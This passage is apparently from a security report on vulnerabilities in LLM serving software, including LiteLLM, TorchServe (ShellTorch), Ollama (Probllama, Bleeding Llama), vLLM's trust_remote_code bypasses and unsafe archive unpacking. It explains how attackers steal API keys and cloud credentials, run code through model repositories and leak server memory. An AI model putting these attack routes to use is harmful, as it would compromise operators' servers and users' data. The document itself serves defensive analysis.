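In the LMDeploy and vLLM cases the attacker wants something inside the network, whereas LiteLLM's CVE-2024-6587 sends a credential out of it. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards applications' requests to model providers such as OpenAI, using a key that the operator has stored. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-6587 Detail*, a caller could set the destination of the forwarded request in version 1.38.10 with the api_base parameter. LiteLLM then sent the request there with the operator's OpenAI key attached.

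An attacker who named their own server could read the key from the incoming request. The attack works even if LiteLLM returns nothing to the caller, because the key is in the outgoing request. A rule that ties each key to its provider would help, because the gateway would then never send an OpenAI key to a host that isn't OpenAI's. Blocking private addresses wouldn't help, since the attacker's server can have a public address.

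The harm is also different, because this flaw let any staff member or application using the gateway obtain the provider's key, which operators install a gateway partly to keep from them. With the key, they could run up charges on the operator's account from anywhere, even after LiteLLM was patched, until the operator replaced the key. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 1.44.8 as the repaired version. Tenable's *CVE-2024-6587* links to reports of a surge in SSRF attacks, including one report from March 2025. This makes it likely that someone has tried to exploit the flaw, but it isn't evidence of how often that worked.

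### Cloud credentials and IMDSv2

The first request in the LMDeploy session went to 169.254.169.254, the address of Amazon's Instance Metadata Service (IMDS). Other clouds have similar services. IMDS gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the machine's role, the set of permissions its owner has given it, so that they can read from cloud storage, for example, without a stored password. In the original version, IMDSv1, any program on the machine could get these credentials with a plain GET request, which is what a forged image link makes the server send.

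IMDSv2 requires a program to obtain a session token with a PUT request and attach it to each later request. An image loader like LMDeploy's can do neither, because the caller chooses only the address. Sysdig calls mandatory tokens the most worthwhile single protection against this type of flaw. That seems right for cloud credentials, because the operator changes only one setting and the protection works even if the model server's own URL check is flawed. But if the machine supports IMDSv2 without making tokens mandatory, a forged request can still succeed without one.

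Sysdig also recommends a hop limit of 1 on the reply that delivers the token. In the usual setup, the reply then expires before it can make the extra hop from the machine to a container. This keeps the token from an intruder inside the container, but also from a model server there that needs cloud storage, so its operator has to supply credentials another way.

IMDSv2 protects only the metadata service. It would have stopped only the first of the six image links in the LMDeploy session. The probes for Redis, MySQL and the web services would still have gone through, as would the callback. It also would not have protected LiteLLM's OpenAI key, which came from the operator rather than Amazon. Amazon's container service uses a separate address, 169.254.170.2, for individual tasks' credentials, so a firewall rule or alert written only for the better-known address will miss requests to it.

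IMDSv2 tokens also don't stop an attacker who can run code on the machine, since that code can send a PUT request as easily as a legitimate program can. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoys captured a credential-stealing program that attackers had tried to start through another LiteLLM feature. The program was written to request an IMDSv2 token and use IMDSv1 if that failed. How much such a program could steal depends on the permissions of the machine's role. Sysdig says these are typically broad on GPU servers and often include access to model files and training data.

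## Loading a model from an address the caller chooses

In remote model loading, a server fetches a model from an address that someone supplies, keeps the files, and may run code they contain. An image loader, by contrast, normally has no use for a file after decoding the picture. Because the danger is in the fetched files, an attacker can put them on a public website, whereas an attacker who uses SSRF wants to reach something inside the network.

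Blocking private addresses and requiring IMDSv2 do little against remote model loading. Remote model loading and server-side request forgery (SSRF) can occur in the same function, because a server that accepts any address for a model can also be pointed at an internal service. Vulnerability databases may then list the whole problem as SSRF, which can mislead operators about the protection they need. Callers can also cause some of the same harm by uploading a file to the server instead of naming an address.

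Operators of vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy normally specify a model when they start the server, and a configuration file that comes with that model can point to a second source. An attacker who writes that file can therefore choose the second source without access to the server, provided an operator loads the model.

### Why a model can be a program

A model is mostly numbers, but the software that loads it may also run code from the same download. Loading weights saved with pickle can run code contained in the weights file, unless the loading program restricts what a pickle may call.

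Some model formats openly include code. TorchServe packs a model into an archive that can contain a handler, a Python file that prepares each request, runs the model and formats the answer. Anyone who supplies the archive can put any code in the handler, and the server will run it.

A third route goes through Hugging Face, a site where people publish models in repositories, which are folders of files with a version history. Its Transformers library includes code for many model designs. Someone with a new design can put their own Python files in the repository, and the auto_map entry in the configuration file, config.json, names the one to use. The library then imports that file, which runs the code in it. This lets people try a new design before the library's developers have added support for it, so Hugging Face can't remove the feature without breaking legitimate models.

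*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) covers five platforms and finds about 45,000 repositories that run code during loading. Most of them presumably do so for ordinary reasons, so the presence of code is a poor warning sign. Much of the malicious code in the study checked for signs of virtual machines such as QEMU or VMware. Malware often includes such checks so that it can behave harmlessly while being scanned. According to the study, Hugging Face has better scanning than the other platforms, but scanning is insufficient on its own.

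*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026) reports on a wave of fake copies of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, that used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fake repositories contained no neural network.

### What weight-only formats remove

The safetensors format stores only weights. A file holds a description of each array of numbers, including its name and shape, followed by the numbers. It cannot specify functions for the loading program to call, so the format removes the risk that comes from pickled weights.

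The safetensors format does not protect against other files in the download. A repository can contain safetensors weights alongside a hostile Python file, and a configuration file can still point to that Python file. The program that reads the weights may also have bugs. An operator cannot tell from any file format whether somebody trained the model to give bad advice or write insecure code.

An operator who sees "safetensors" on a model's page may mistakenly assume that nothing in the download can run code. *An Empirical Study* found widespread confusion among developers about the settings that allow code from a model's repository to run, and limited adoption of safetensors.

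### ShellTorch: an open port and an open list

TorchServe was PyTorch's model server, maintained by Amazon and Meta. In July 2023, researchers at Oligo Security told the two companies that a stranger could take over a TorchServe installation that used the default configuration. The researchers named the set of weaknesses ShellTorch.

The attack started at the management port, 8081, which required no authentication. According to TorchServe's documentation, only programs on the same machine could connect to this port. Oligo found that the project's configuration file bound it to 0.0.0.0, and that the official container's start script always printed 127.0.0.1, whatever the real address was. The start-up message therefore appeared to confirm the documentation's incorrect claim.

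A caller could use this port to register a model, or a workflow that chained several models, by giving a URL. Operators could restrict those URLs to certain patterns with the allowed_urls setting, but TorchServe accepted any address by default. The documentation listed the setting under performance tuning, where few people would look for a security control.

After TorchServe had fetched an archive, its author had several ways to run code on the server:

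- The handler was the simplest, since TorchServe runs handlers by design.
- The workflow's settings were in YAML, a text format. TorchServe read them with a Java library, SnakeYAML, in a mode that let the file create arbitrary Java objects. This is much the same problem as pickle, and the library has a safer mode that TorchServe's developers could have used.
- The unpacking code let an archive write files outside its own folder, where they could replace code that the server would load later.

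Fixing the YAML and unpacking bugs would have left the handler route open, since it needed only a reachable, unauthenticated management port and an allowed_urls setting that permitted any URL.

TorchServe's URL default has its own identifier, CVE-2023-43654, and OSV's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) classifies it as SSRF with a score of 10.0. LMDeploy's image loader has the same classification and a score of 7.5. Both are classified as SSRF because of how the servers came to send a request, but only TorchServe also executed what it received.

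Version 0.8.2 added a warning for operators who leave allowed_urls at its default. Oligo Security's *ShellTorch* notes that this is not a full fix. As with vLLM's list of allowed domains, an operator who updates without changing the setting still runs a server that fetches from any address. GCVE's *TorchServe Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023) says users are responsible for configuring the setting, though not everyone agrees. It also says there are no known workarounds, but restricting allowed_urls would be one.

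The record now also includes an entry from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on attacks, which marks the flaw as exploited with 70% confidence. The entry is based on 48 connections to decoy servers on 20 October 2026. People were therefore still trying the attack three years after Oligo reported it, but the entry doesn't show that anyone broke into a real server. Shadowserver reports first seeing the attack in November 2025. Earlier attempts seem likely, because Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, included a working exploit soon after the disclosure. The flaw is not in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

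Later releases of TorchServe went further than a warning and, according to PyTorch, by default require a token from callers and don't let them control models through the API. These defaults would have stopped a stranger at the first step. But several of the project's own example commands for language models turn off the token check, so people who copy them lose that protection. PyTorch no longer maintains TorchServe and plans no security patches. August 2025 data from Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists the repository as archived.

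### Probllama: a file name from a hostile registry

Ollama's pull function normally downloads models from the project's own registry, but a caller can name a different one. *Probllama* (2024), by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a malicious registry could exploit this.

A registry first sends a manifest, which lists the model's files. Each file has a digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Ollama used the digest to name the file on disk but didn't check the digest's format. A registry could therefore send a file path instead of a digest, and Ollama would write the file wherever that path led. This kind of flaw is called path traversal.

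The researchers used CVE-2024-37032, a vulnerability in Ollama, to alter a system file and run their own code. A related trick with the push function made the server upload files from its own disk. The vulnerability was worst in Ollama's Docker container, where the server ran with root privileges and listened on all interfaces. Outside the container, Ollama listened only on the loopback address by default, so other machines could not call the pull function directly.

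Safetensors would not have helped here, because the attack didn't depend on running the model's own code. The flaw was that Ollama didn't check the format of the digest when downloading a model. This was easier to fix than ShellTorch. A real digest consists of 64 hexadecimal digits, as Wiz's *CVE-2024-37032* notes, so Ollama only had to reject anything else. Wiz reported the problem on 5 May 2024. Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours later and released it in version 0.1.34 on 8 May.

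The update contained the whole fix, so operators who installed it had no setting to change. But pull still worked without authentication, so strangers could keep loading models onto exposed servers. Researchers have since counted some of the models loaded this way.

### Repository code that ran despite a refusal

Transformers has a setting, trust_remote_code, that controls whether it may run Python files from a model's repository. The setting is off by default, and vLLM offers the same option as --trust-remote-code. With it off, a model that needs its own code should fail to load, but several releases of vLLM and other programs ran the code anyway.

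| Software and flaw | Why the refusal had no effect | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-66448 | One model's configuration class never checked the setting | Fixed in 0.11.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 | The code that identifies a model at startup never checked it | Fixed in 0.14.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-27893 | Code for two models always passed on "yes" | Fixed in 0.18.0 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-7669 | A retry switched the setting on | 0.5.9 and earlier affected |
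| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | The model's own configuration file overrode the user's choice | 5.2.0 affected |
| Diffusers, three CVEs | The check and the loading step could see different files | Fixed in 0.38.0 |

NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* describes an attack that uses two repositories. The operator chooses one that looks harmless, but its auto_map entry points to another that contains the malicious code. An operator could read every file in the chosen repository, find no code, and still run the attacker's program. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) calls the flaw critical because it breaks a safety boundary that vLLM promises in its documentation. Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448* cites severity scores of 8.8 from NVD and 7.1 from GitHub, both high rather than critical.

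The next flaw that vLLM's developers fixed was broader. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that vLLM read a model's auto_map entries at startup and ran the code they named without checking the setting, before the server had answered any requests. An API key or a firewall against incoming connections would have made no difference, because the operator had brought the code in.

After both repairs, the code for two model families, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, still loaded some components with the setting fixed at "yes". According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), the flaw survived because it was in separate code paths that the earlier patches didn't touch. Operators who never use either model may still be exposed, because a repository's configuration file declares which kind of model it contains, and an attacker writes that file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity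 institute, covers the same vLLM flaw in the same two files under another number, but classifies it as path traversal, which doesn't match its own description.

SGLang's override was harder to notice. According to VulDB's *Submit #799263*, SGLang first loaded the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with repository code disabled. If Transformers returned a certain generic type of tokenizer, SGLang tried again with the code enabled and logged nothing. The reporter also called Transformers directly with the same model and repository code disabled, and it did not run the code, which places the fault in SGLang. NVD's *CVE-2026-7669 Detail* describes the attack as manipulating the setting with the value "False", which is confusing because a careful operator would choose that value.

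OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a similar failure in Transformers, involving LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The library took the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration file and applied it to a nested component, so the author of an untrusted repository could enable the setting without the user's consent.

### Checking in the wrong place

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, did check the setting, but the check was separate from the code it was supposed to guard. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe several ways around it. In one, a formatting quirk made the loader look for a file that the check had ignored. In another, the library fetched the repository's configuration once for the check and again for loading, so an attacker who changed it in between could run code that had not been checked.

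*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only on a first download. Hitting a particular victim would be hard, but the owner of a popular repository could briefly publish a malicious version and would probably catch some of the many people downloading at the time. DNS rebinding exploits the same kind of gap.

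Hugging Face's fix moved the check to the step that loads the code, so every route to execution has to pass it, including routes that developers add later. vLLM's developers instead found and fixed one route at a time, which may explain why they needed three releases.

A check can also come too late to keep unwanted files off the machine. *Vulnerability Note VU#456290*, published in September 2026 by CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, described a Transformers function that saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking for consent. If the user refused, the library left the file on disk without running it. CERT/CC warns that when several jobs share a cache, a later load that the user does trust might pick up the old file. Hugging Face had not issued a patch when the note appeared.

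These advisories describe what an attacker could do and don't report victims. They are still good evidence against relying on the setting alone, because the failures occurred in four separate codebases and the setting was often the only thing protecting the operator's machine from a repository's author.

### Is it a flaw if loading models is the purpose?

A model server has to load models, and Wiz describes running remote code on TorchServe as "a built-in feature". Arguably, an operator who exposes such a feature, or gives it a bad model, is at fault.

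LMDeploy is a good test of that argument. Before version 0.13.0, it always allowed repository code to run and gave the operator no way to refuse, according to GitHub's *LMDeploy* (2026). In *LMDeploy*, ibondarenko1 (2026), who reported one of the two overlapping CVEs, first described it as a supply-chain attack but later retracted this. No trusted supplier had been compromised, and no attacker reached the server over the network. The user typed the name of a repository and LMDeploy loaded it. ibondarenko1 therefore reclassified the problem as a missing safe default and lowered the severity score to 5.5, although Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42668* (2026) lists 7.8.

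The remaining complaint was that people who follow a tutorial and mistype a name shouldn't end up running a stranger's Python. That seems right, and the case is stronger for automated systems. A pipeline that fetches the latest version of a repository every night will run whatever the repository's author added that day, without even the choice a person makes when loading a model by hand.

A workable test for a flaw is whether loading the model gives somebody power over the machine that its owner didn't mean to give them. A researcher who loads their own model on their own workstation gains no power, since they could have run the same code directly. In ShellTorch a stranger gained control of a server, so the default configuration was flawed even though the handler worked as designed. Probllama is a flaw even if only colleagues can reach the server, because permission to download a model doesn't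 include permission to overwrite system files.

In the vLLM and SGLang cases, the repository's author gained power that the operator had explicitly refused to give. These are flaws on any reading, because the operator had used the control that the developers provided. LMDeploy's operators had neither agreed nor refused, so reasonable people can score the same behaviour very differently.

The test has a different result for a company that rents out GPUs and lets customers run models with their own code. Limiting customers to a list of allowed addresses or refusing to run code from repositories would defeat the purpose of that service. The company has to keep each customer's code away from other customers' data and the company's own credentials, so the flaw to look for is a gap in that separation.

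## Uploaded files and model files from unknown callers

A caller can also send a file to a model server in the request, instead of giving the server an address to fetch it from. The server then stores the file, unpacks it if it is an archive, or parses its structure to use the contents. Limits on outbound connections can't block these uploads, because the server makes no outbound connection to get them.

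Callers can also upload data through functions other than general file storage. Hou and colleagues also list 10 endpoints for fine-tuning, some of which accept training data, and 3 for uploading and searching document collections.

An uploaded file comes with metadata that the sender can make up. If the server acts on this metadata without checking it, the result depends on which part is false.

| Failure | What the sender controls | What the server does |
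|---|---|---|
| Path traversal by upload | The file's name | Saves the file outside the upload folder |
| Unsafe unpacking | The paths listed inside an archive | Writes some of the contents outside the destination folder |
| Parsing flaw | The sizes stated in a model file | Reads or writes memory beyond the data it received |

It's hard to say how common these flaws are. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects. They traced 54 of them (10.2%) to poor handling of model files, prompt templates, datasets and the like, most often unsafe deserialization while loading a model. Mishandling an uploaded file's name would probably be counted instead among the conventional flaws, which make up 81.5% of the total. The mix also partly reflects where bug hunters looked, since 348 of the 529 reports came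 from huntr, a site that pays people to find bugs.

### File names chosen by the caller

Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often run in front of Ollama, lets users attach files to a prompt. KoreLogic's *KL-001-2024-006* (2024) explains that the server took the file's name from the request and added it to the path of the upload folder. Operating systems read two dots in a path as the parent folder, so a user could choose a file name that placed the file anywhere the server's account could write.

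A misplaced file has no effect until a program reads it. In KoreLogic's two examples, an attacker could supply a malicious pickled model, which runs its code when a program loads it, or replace the list of keys accepted for remote login over SSH, which would let the attacker log in.

Exploiting this flaw, CVE-2024-6707, required a login to use the upload function. This requirement does little to stop unknown callers if anyone can register, but it is a real obstacle when a company creates its staff's accounts itself. The developers released KoreLogic's patch in version 0.1.117 on 3 April 2024, four months before the advisory appeared.

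SGLang later had the same flaw, but attackers didn't need to log in to exploit it. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-7302, in SGLang's image and video generation code. Antiproof, which found it, traced it to two functions that accept pictures or video for editing. SGLang prefixed the caller's file name with a request identifier, which helps keep uploads apart, but left the rest of the name unchanged. An attacker needs only HTTP access to a server where the operator has enabled image and video generation.

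Antiproof counts the flaw among three that let a stranger run code on the server, and scores it 9.1. CERT/CC classes it as a file write and uses "remote code execution" only for the other two. CERT/CC's narrower description seems better because the outcome depends on which files the server's account can overwrite and whether anything executes them. The distinction makes little practical difference if the server runs as root.

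Antiproof reported the problem to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March 2026. CERT/CC published its note on 18 May after getting no response from them. Kodem's *CVE-2026-7302* lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.12 as affected and gives no fixed version, which leaves operators with CERT/CC's advice to block access to the interface from untrusted networks. The repair looks easy, since a server can generate its own name for each stored file and keep the caller's name only as a label.

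### Archives that write outside their folder

Renaming an uploaded archive doesn't make it safe to extract, because a ZIP or tar file stores a path for every file inside it. A program that extracts files to those paths without checking them can write anywhere its account allows, a flaw often called Zip Slip.

Ollama had this flaw in 2024. Red Hat's *Bug 2353591 (CVE-2024-7773)* (2025) describes it in version 0.1.37, and Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2024-3104* lists 0.1.47 as the first fixed version. An attacker could place a system file and a malicious library on the machine to run code. The earlier fix for Probllama hadn't covered the code that unpacked ZIP files. NVD's *CVE-2024-7773* (2025) lists that number as a rejected duplicate of CVE-2024-45436.

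TorchServe had unsafe unpacking code from version 0.1.0 until 0.9.0, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48299*. An operator who moved to 0.8.2 because of ShellTorch therefore got the new warning about URLs but still had the unsafe code.

Similar flaws were found in several serving tools in March 2026. Aikido (2026) found that KServe, which runs model servers on clusters of machines, did not check where it wrote files from a tar archive, so an attacker could add files. Another KServe function used part of an unchecked URL to decide which file to delete, so an attacker could also remove files. Version 0.17.0 fixed both flaws.

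MLflow, a tool for tracking and packaging models, had unsafe unpacking code in more than one place. OSV's *CVE-2025-15031* (2026) describes code that calls Python's standard unpacking function without checking the paths. OSV's *CVE-2025-15036* (2026) describes the same omission in a different function, and MLflow's developers fixed that one in version 3.7.0.

BentoML, a library for building model-serving applications, did check that every path in an archive stayed inside the destination folder when unpacking it. But an archive can also contain symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27905* (2026), BentoML checked where the link itself would be placed but not where it pointed, so a link inside the folder could lead outside it. BentoML 1.4.36 fixed the check.

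### Bleeding Llama

Ollama identifies an uploaded model file by a hash of its contents, which removes the problem of hostile file names, but it still has to parse the file. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, describes how a stranger could send a model file with false sizes and get back part of the server's memory, including other people's conversations. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-7482.

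The file format is GGUF, which is common for models that people run on their own machines. A GGUF file contains tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions, and records each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and data position. The attack needs no code in the file, so avoiding pickle did not protect operators against it.

Ollama can convert a model's numbers to a different precision while importing it, a step called quantization. For example, storing each number in two bytes instead of four halves the size. Ollama calculated how many numbers to convert by multiplying the dimensions given in the file, so a 3 by 3 by 3 tensor had 27. It did not check whether the file contained that much data.

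In Cyera's demonstration, the file described a tensor of a million numbers but supplied only a fraction of them. Ollama converted the real data, then continued into whatever came next on the heap, the part of memory where a program keeps its working data. Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that attempts such an out-of-bounds read. But for this conversion Ollama used Go's "unsafe" package, which bypasses that protection for low-level work.

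The converted numbers become the new model's weights, so Ollama wrote the leaked memory to disk as part of the model the caller had asked it to create. Most conversions round the numbers, which would have garbled any text in the memory, but Cyera found one that preserved it.

At that stage the data was still on the victim's disk. The attacker got it out with Ollama's push function, which uploads a model to a registry that the caller could choose. Publishing to Ollama's own library requires an account, but an attacker can run a registry that doesn't. The attack took three requests without a password.

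Cyera tried this on a server that three people were using from their own machines. The copied memory contained user prompts, system prompts from other models, and environment variables, where operators often store API keys. If developers route a coding assistant such as Claude Code through the server, the memory may also contain their source code and the assistant's tool output.

Cyera says an attacker can extract the entire memory of the Ollama process. The demonstration supports a slightly weaker claim, because each read copies whatever memory follows the uploaded data. But an attacker can repeat the request, so an operator deciding which passwords to replace should probably assume that every password in the process's memory has leaked.

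GCVE (2026) scores the vulnerability 9.1 (critical) under CVSS 3.1 but 8.8 (high) under CVSS 4.0. Both scores include a high impact on availability, although the record describes a leak and no outage. The analysts may have reasoned that reading too far past the data could crash the server. Without the availability impact, the CVSS 3.1 score would be 7.5, the same as for LMDeploy's image loader.

Cyera also states that Ollama listens on all interfaces by default. That matches the Docker container's behavior, but the CVE record lists 127.0.0.1 as the usual default.

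### A fix in February, a warning in May

CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes CVE-2026-5757, a flaw nearly identical to the one Cyera found. Jeremy Brown discovered CVE-2026-5757 with the help of AI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports its finding to Ollama |
| 9 February | CERT/CC notifies Ollama of Brown's finding |
| 25 February | Ollama answers Cyera and shares a fix, which goes into version 0.17.1 |
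| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for a CVE identifier |
| 22 April | CERT/CC publishes Brown's finding and says there is no patch |
| 28 April | Echo, a company that can also assign identifiers, assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 2 May | Cyera publishes its technical report |
| 4 May | The full CVE record appears |

The fix was therefore public for more than nine weeks before Cyera explained what it was for. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the release notes for 0.17.1 did not mention a security fix. Operators had little reason to upgrade quickly, and scanners that look for CVE identifiers had nothing to match. But anyone could read the code change, which the developers had titled "ensure tensor size is valid", and work out what older versions failed to check. Cyera had raised this risk with Ollama on 26 February and suggested a GitHub advisory as a quicker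 alternative to MITRE.

CERT/CC added to the confusion by telling operators that no patch existed, eight weeks after version 0.17.1 came out. NewMaxx points out that nobody has publicly established whether that version also fixes CVE-2026-5757. It probably stops the leak, since CERT/CC blames a missing comparison between the stated and actual sizes, and the fix adds that comparison. But CERT/CC also mentions writing to memory, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757* lists a further type of memory error that a size check might not prevent. MITRE's record names only version 0.13.5 as affected, so a scanner that checked only for that version would miss every other vulnerable release.

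There is no good evidence of how often anyone used either flaw. NewMaxx knew of no confirmed victims of Bleeding Llama on 10 May, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) listed no known exploitation of Brown's finding in November. GCVE's record includes a 10 May estimate from EPSS, an automated forecasting system, that put the chance of Bleeding Llama being exploited within 30 days at about 0.1%, although Cyera had called the flaw "immediately and broadly exploitable". Neither the forecast nor the lack of confirmed victims is very reassuring. The public record was less than a week old when EPSS made its estimate, and according to NewMaxx an attack neither crashes the server nor causes an error in its logs. A network log might still show a model being sent to an unfamiliar registry.

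Updating in May stopped further leaks but could not undo earlier ones, so Cyera advises replacing any keys and passwords that were in the memory of a server reachable from the internet. The update left the upload, create and push functions open to anyone who can connect, so strangers could reach any future parsing flaw just as easily.

Automatic updates would normally shorten such a gap, but NewMaxx describes two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater. It did not verify the signature on a downloaded installer, and it let the update server's reply influence where the file was saved. An attacker who could tamper with that reply could plant a program that ran at every login. Ollama had published no fix by 10 May.

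### The same bug on a desktop and on a server

A model server with an open upload function parses files from anyone, as often as they send them. An attacker can therefore exploit a parsing bug without anyone else's help, whereas exploiting one in a desktop picture viewer requires persuading somebody to open a picture. The CVSS metric for "user interaction" is "none" for Bleeding Llama, and CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack.

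ZeroPath describes an attack on users of Keras, a library for building neural networks, in which someone disguises a malicious archive as model weights or a dataset and a victim downloads it. Keras checked the paths in the archive against the wrong folder, so practically any path passed if the program was running from the top-level folder of a container. Python 3.12 added its own filter, which Keras used on versions 3.12 and 3.13, so people on Python 3.11 had only the faulty check.

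In MITRE's *CVE-2026-11816* (2026), CISA assesses that attackers can't automate the Keras attack, which makes sense if each victim has to fetch the archive. But the record also lists Red Hat's package of the KServe storage initializer, which downloads models before a server starts, without anyone opening a file by hand. If customers of a shared cluster can choose their own models, one of them could supply the archive and the cluster would download and open it.

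Analysts scoring such flaws have to guess who will deliver the file, and their guesses differ.

| Flaw | Score | Where the attacker has to be | Does a victim have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | 9.1 | Anywhere on the network | No |
| MLflow, CVE-2025-15036 | 9.6 | Anywhere on the network | Yes |
| MLflow, CVE-2025-15031 | 8.1 | On an adjacent network | No |
| BentoML, CVE-2026-27905 | 8.6 (CVSS 4.0) | On the machine itself | No |

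The two MLflow flaws are nearly the same mistake in the same program, so the differences between their rows mostly reflect the attack each rating assumes rather than the code. BentoML's rating fits a developer who unpacks an archive on a workstation, but it would be too low for a service that passes customers' archives to the same function. An operator can judge the severity for a particular installation by checking who can trigger the unpacking.

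Ollama can fall on either side of this boundary. Suppose a laptop's owner imports a malicious GGUF file into an old version that only local programs can reach. The out-of-bounds read still happens, but the copied memory stays in a model on the owner's disk. The attacker gets it only if the owner publishes that model or something else on the laptop sends it out. Bleeding Llama is much worse on a shared server because the attacker can both submit the file and collect the result, and because the memory holds other people's data. Unsafe unpacking can do damage on the laptop too, because the attacker doesn't need to get anything back. Once someone has been tricked into opening a malicious archive, it can overwrite a startup script.

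## Ports that inference processes use to talk to each other

When a model server runs on several GPUs or machines, its processes also receive messages from one another. Developers have often assumed that these messages can only come from within the server, so their code doesn't check the sender. An attacker's options depend on which program listens for connections and which one deserializes the messages. These can be different programs on different machines, so a list of open ports shows only part of the risk.

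### Ways to divide the work

A language model consists of layers that process the text one after another. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds some complete layers and passes its output to the next, which takes much less communication.

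Red Hat AI Services' *Distributed Serving* recommends tensor parallelism for models that fit on one machine, and tensor parallelism combined with pipeline parallelism for models that need several. In its example of two machines with eight GPUs each, each machine holds half the layers, and its eight GPUs share the work on every layer. Only the data passed between the two halves has to cross the network. An operator can also run tensor parallelism across both machines, but the GPUs then constantly exchange partial results over the network as well.

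In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and handles its own requests. The copies of an ordinary model barely need to communicate. But vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* explains that the copies of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts (the experts), have to synchronize on every pass. If one copy is busy, the idle ones run empty "dummy" passes to keep up. A separate coordinator process communicates with all the copies.

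How an operator spreads requests over the copies also affects which machines outsiders can reach. In vLLM's simplest mode, one machine runs the API servers and the others run only engines, so only the first has to accept outside requests. In its hybrid mode, every machine has its own HTTP interface behind a load balancer.

Operators can also use separate servers for reading the prompt (prefill) and generating the answer (decode). On a shared server, a long new prompt can delay answers already in progress. According to vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)*, separating the two phases lets operators tune the wait for the first token independently of the speed of later tokens, but doesn't increase throughput. Each phase can then run on the type of machine that suits it, according to *Prefill/decode disaggregation* in the documentation for Ray, a framework for distributed Python programs.

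The prefill server has to send its KV cache to the decode server, and the cache can be large. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, the cache takes up about 328 kilobytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. vLLM supports nine types of connector for the transfer. In the setup that NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving* describes, each vLLM worker also needs its own port for a side channel, so adding workers adds internal ports.

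| Arrangement | What travels | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results | At every layer, for every token |
| Pipeline parallelism | The output of a group of layers | At every handover between groups |
| Data parallelism | Requests, answers and load reports, plus expert data in mixture-of-experts models | With each request, or on every pass for expert data |
| Separate prefill and decode | The KV cache and messages describing it | For each prompt |

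### How far speed explains the missing checks

PyTorch's performance argument for leaving out authorization and encryption is strongest for tensor parallelism. If a model with 100 layers generates 50 tokens per second, its GPUs exchange partial results at least 5,000 times per second. If encryption delayed each exchange by 20 microseconds, the GPUs would spend a tenth of every second waiting on encryption.

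The argument is much weaker for control messages, which coordinate the work. A message that describes an array's shape, or notifies another process that it can free some memory, is tiny compared with a KV cache. Several of the flaws below are in control channels, while the bulk data travels separately between GPUs. Processes can also authenticate once, when a connection opens, without adding work to each later message.

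Convenience seems to explain the choice of pickle better than speed does. PyZMQ, the library that lets Python programs use ZeroMQ, has built-in functions for sending pickled objects. Its documentation says they are meant for convenience and demonstration, "not for performance or safety".

### TCPStore: finding the other processes

Processes on different machines need each other's addresses before they can exchange data. PyTorch provides TCPStore for this, a small shared table of names and values. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017) describes a server that holds the table and clients that connect to it. A typical start goes like this:

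1. One process, normally number 0 in the group, starts the server and listens on a port.
2. The other processes connect to that port.
3. Each process writes its own connection details into the table and reads those of the others.
4. The processes open direct connections and use them for the heavy traffic.

The functions for reading, overwriting and deleting entries don't require a password. Anyone who can reach the port can therefore interfere with the group, for example by deleting an entry that a process is waiting for.

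TCPStore treats values as plain bytes and doesn't unpickle them. Malicious code can run only when a program reads a value from the table and unpickles it. That program may be a client with no open port of its own. PyTorch also has functions that use pickle to send whole Python objects between processes.

By default, a TCPStore server listens on all interfaces. A developer could reasonably expect it to listen only on the address given in the host_name parameter, because the documentation describes that as the address the server "should run on". The vLLM project warns that the server can listen on all interfaces even when the whole model runs on one machine, because vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features there too. An operator with a single four-GPU server may therefore have an open internal port without setting up a cluster.

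### ZeroMQ: the receiver need not be the listener

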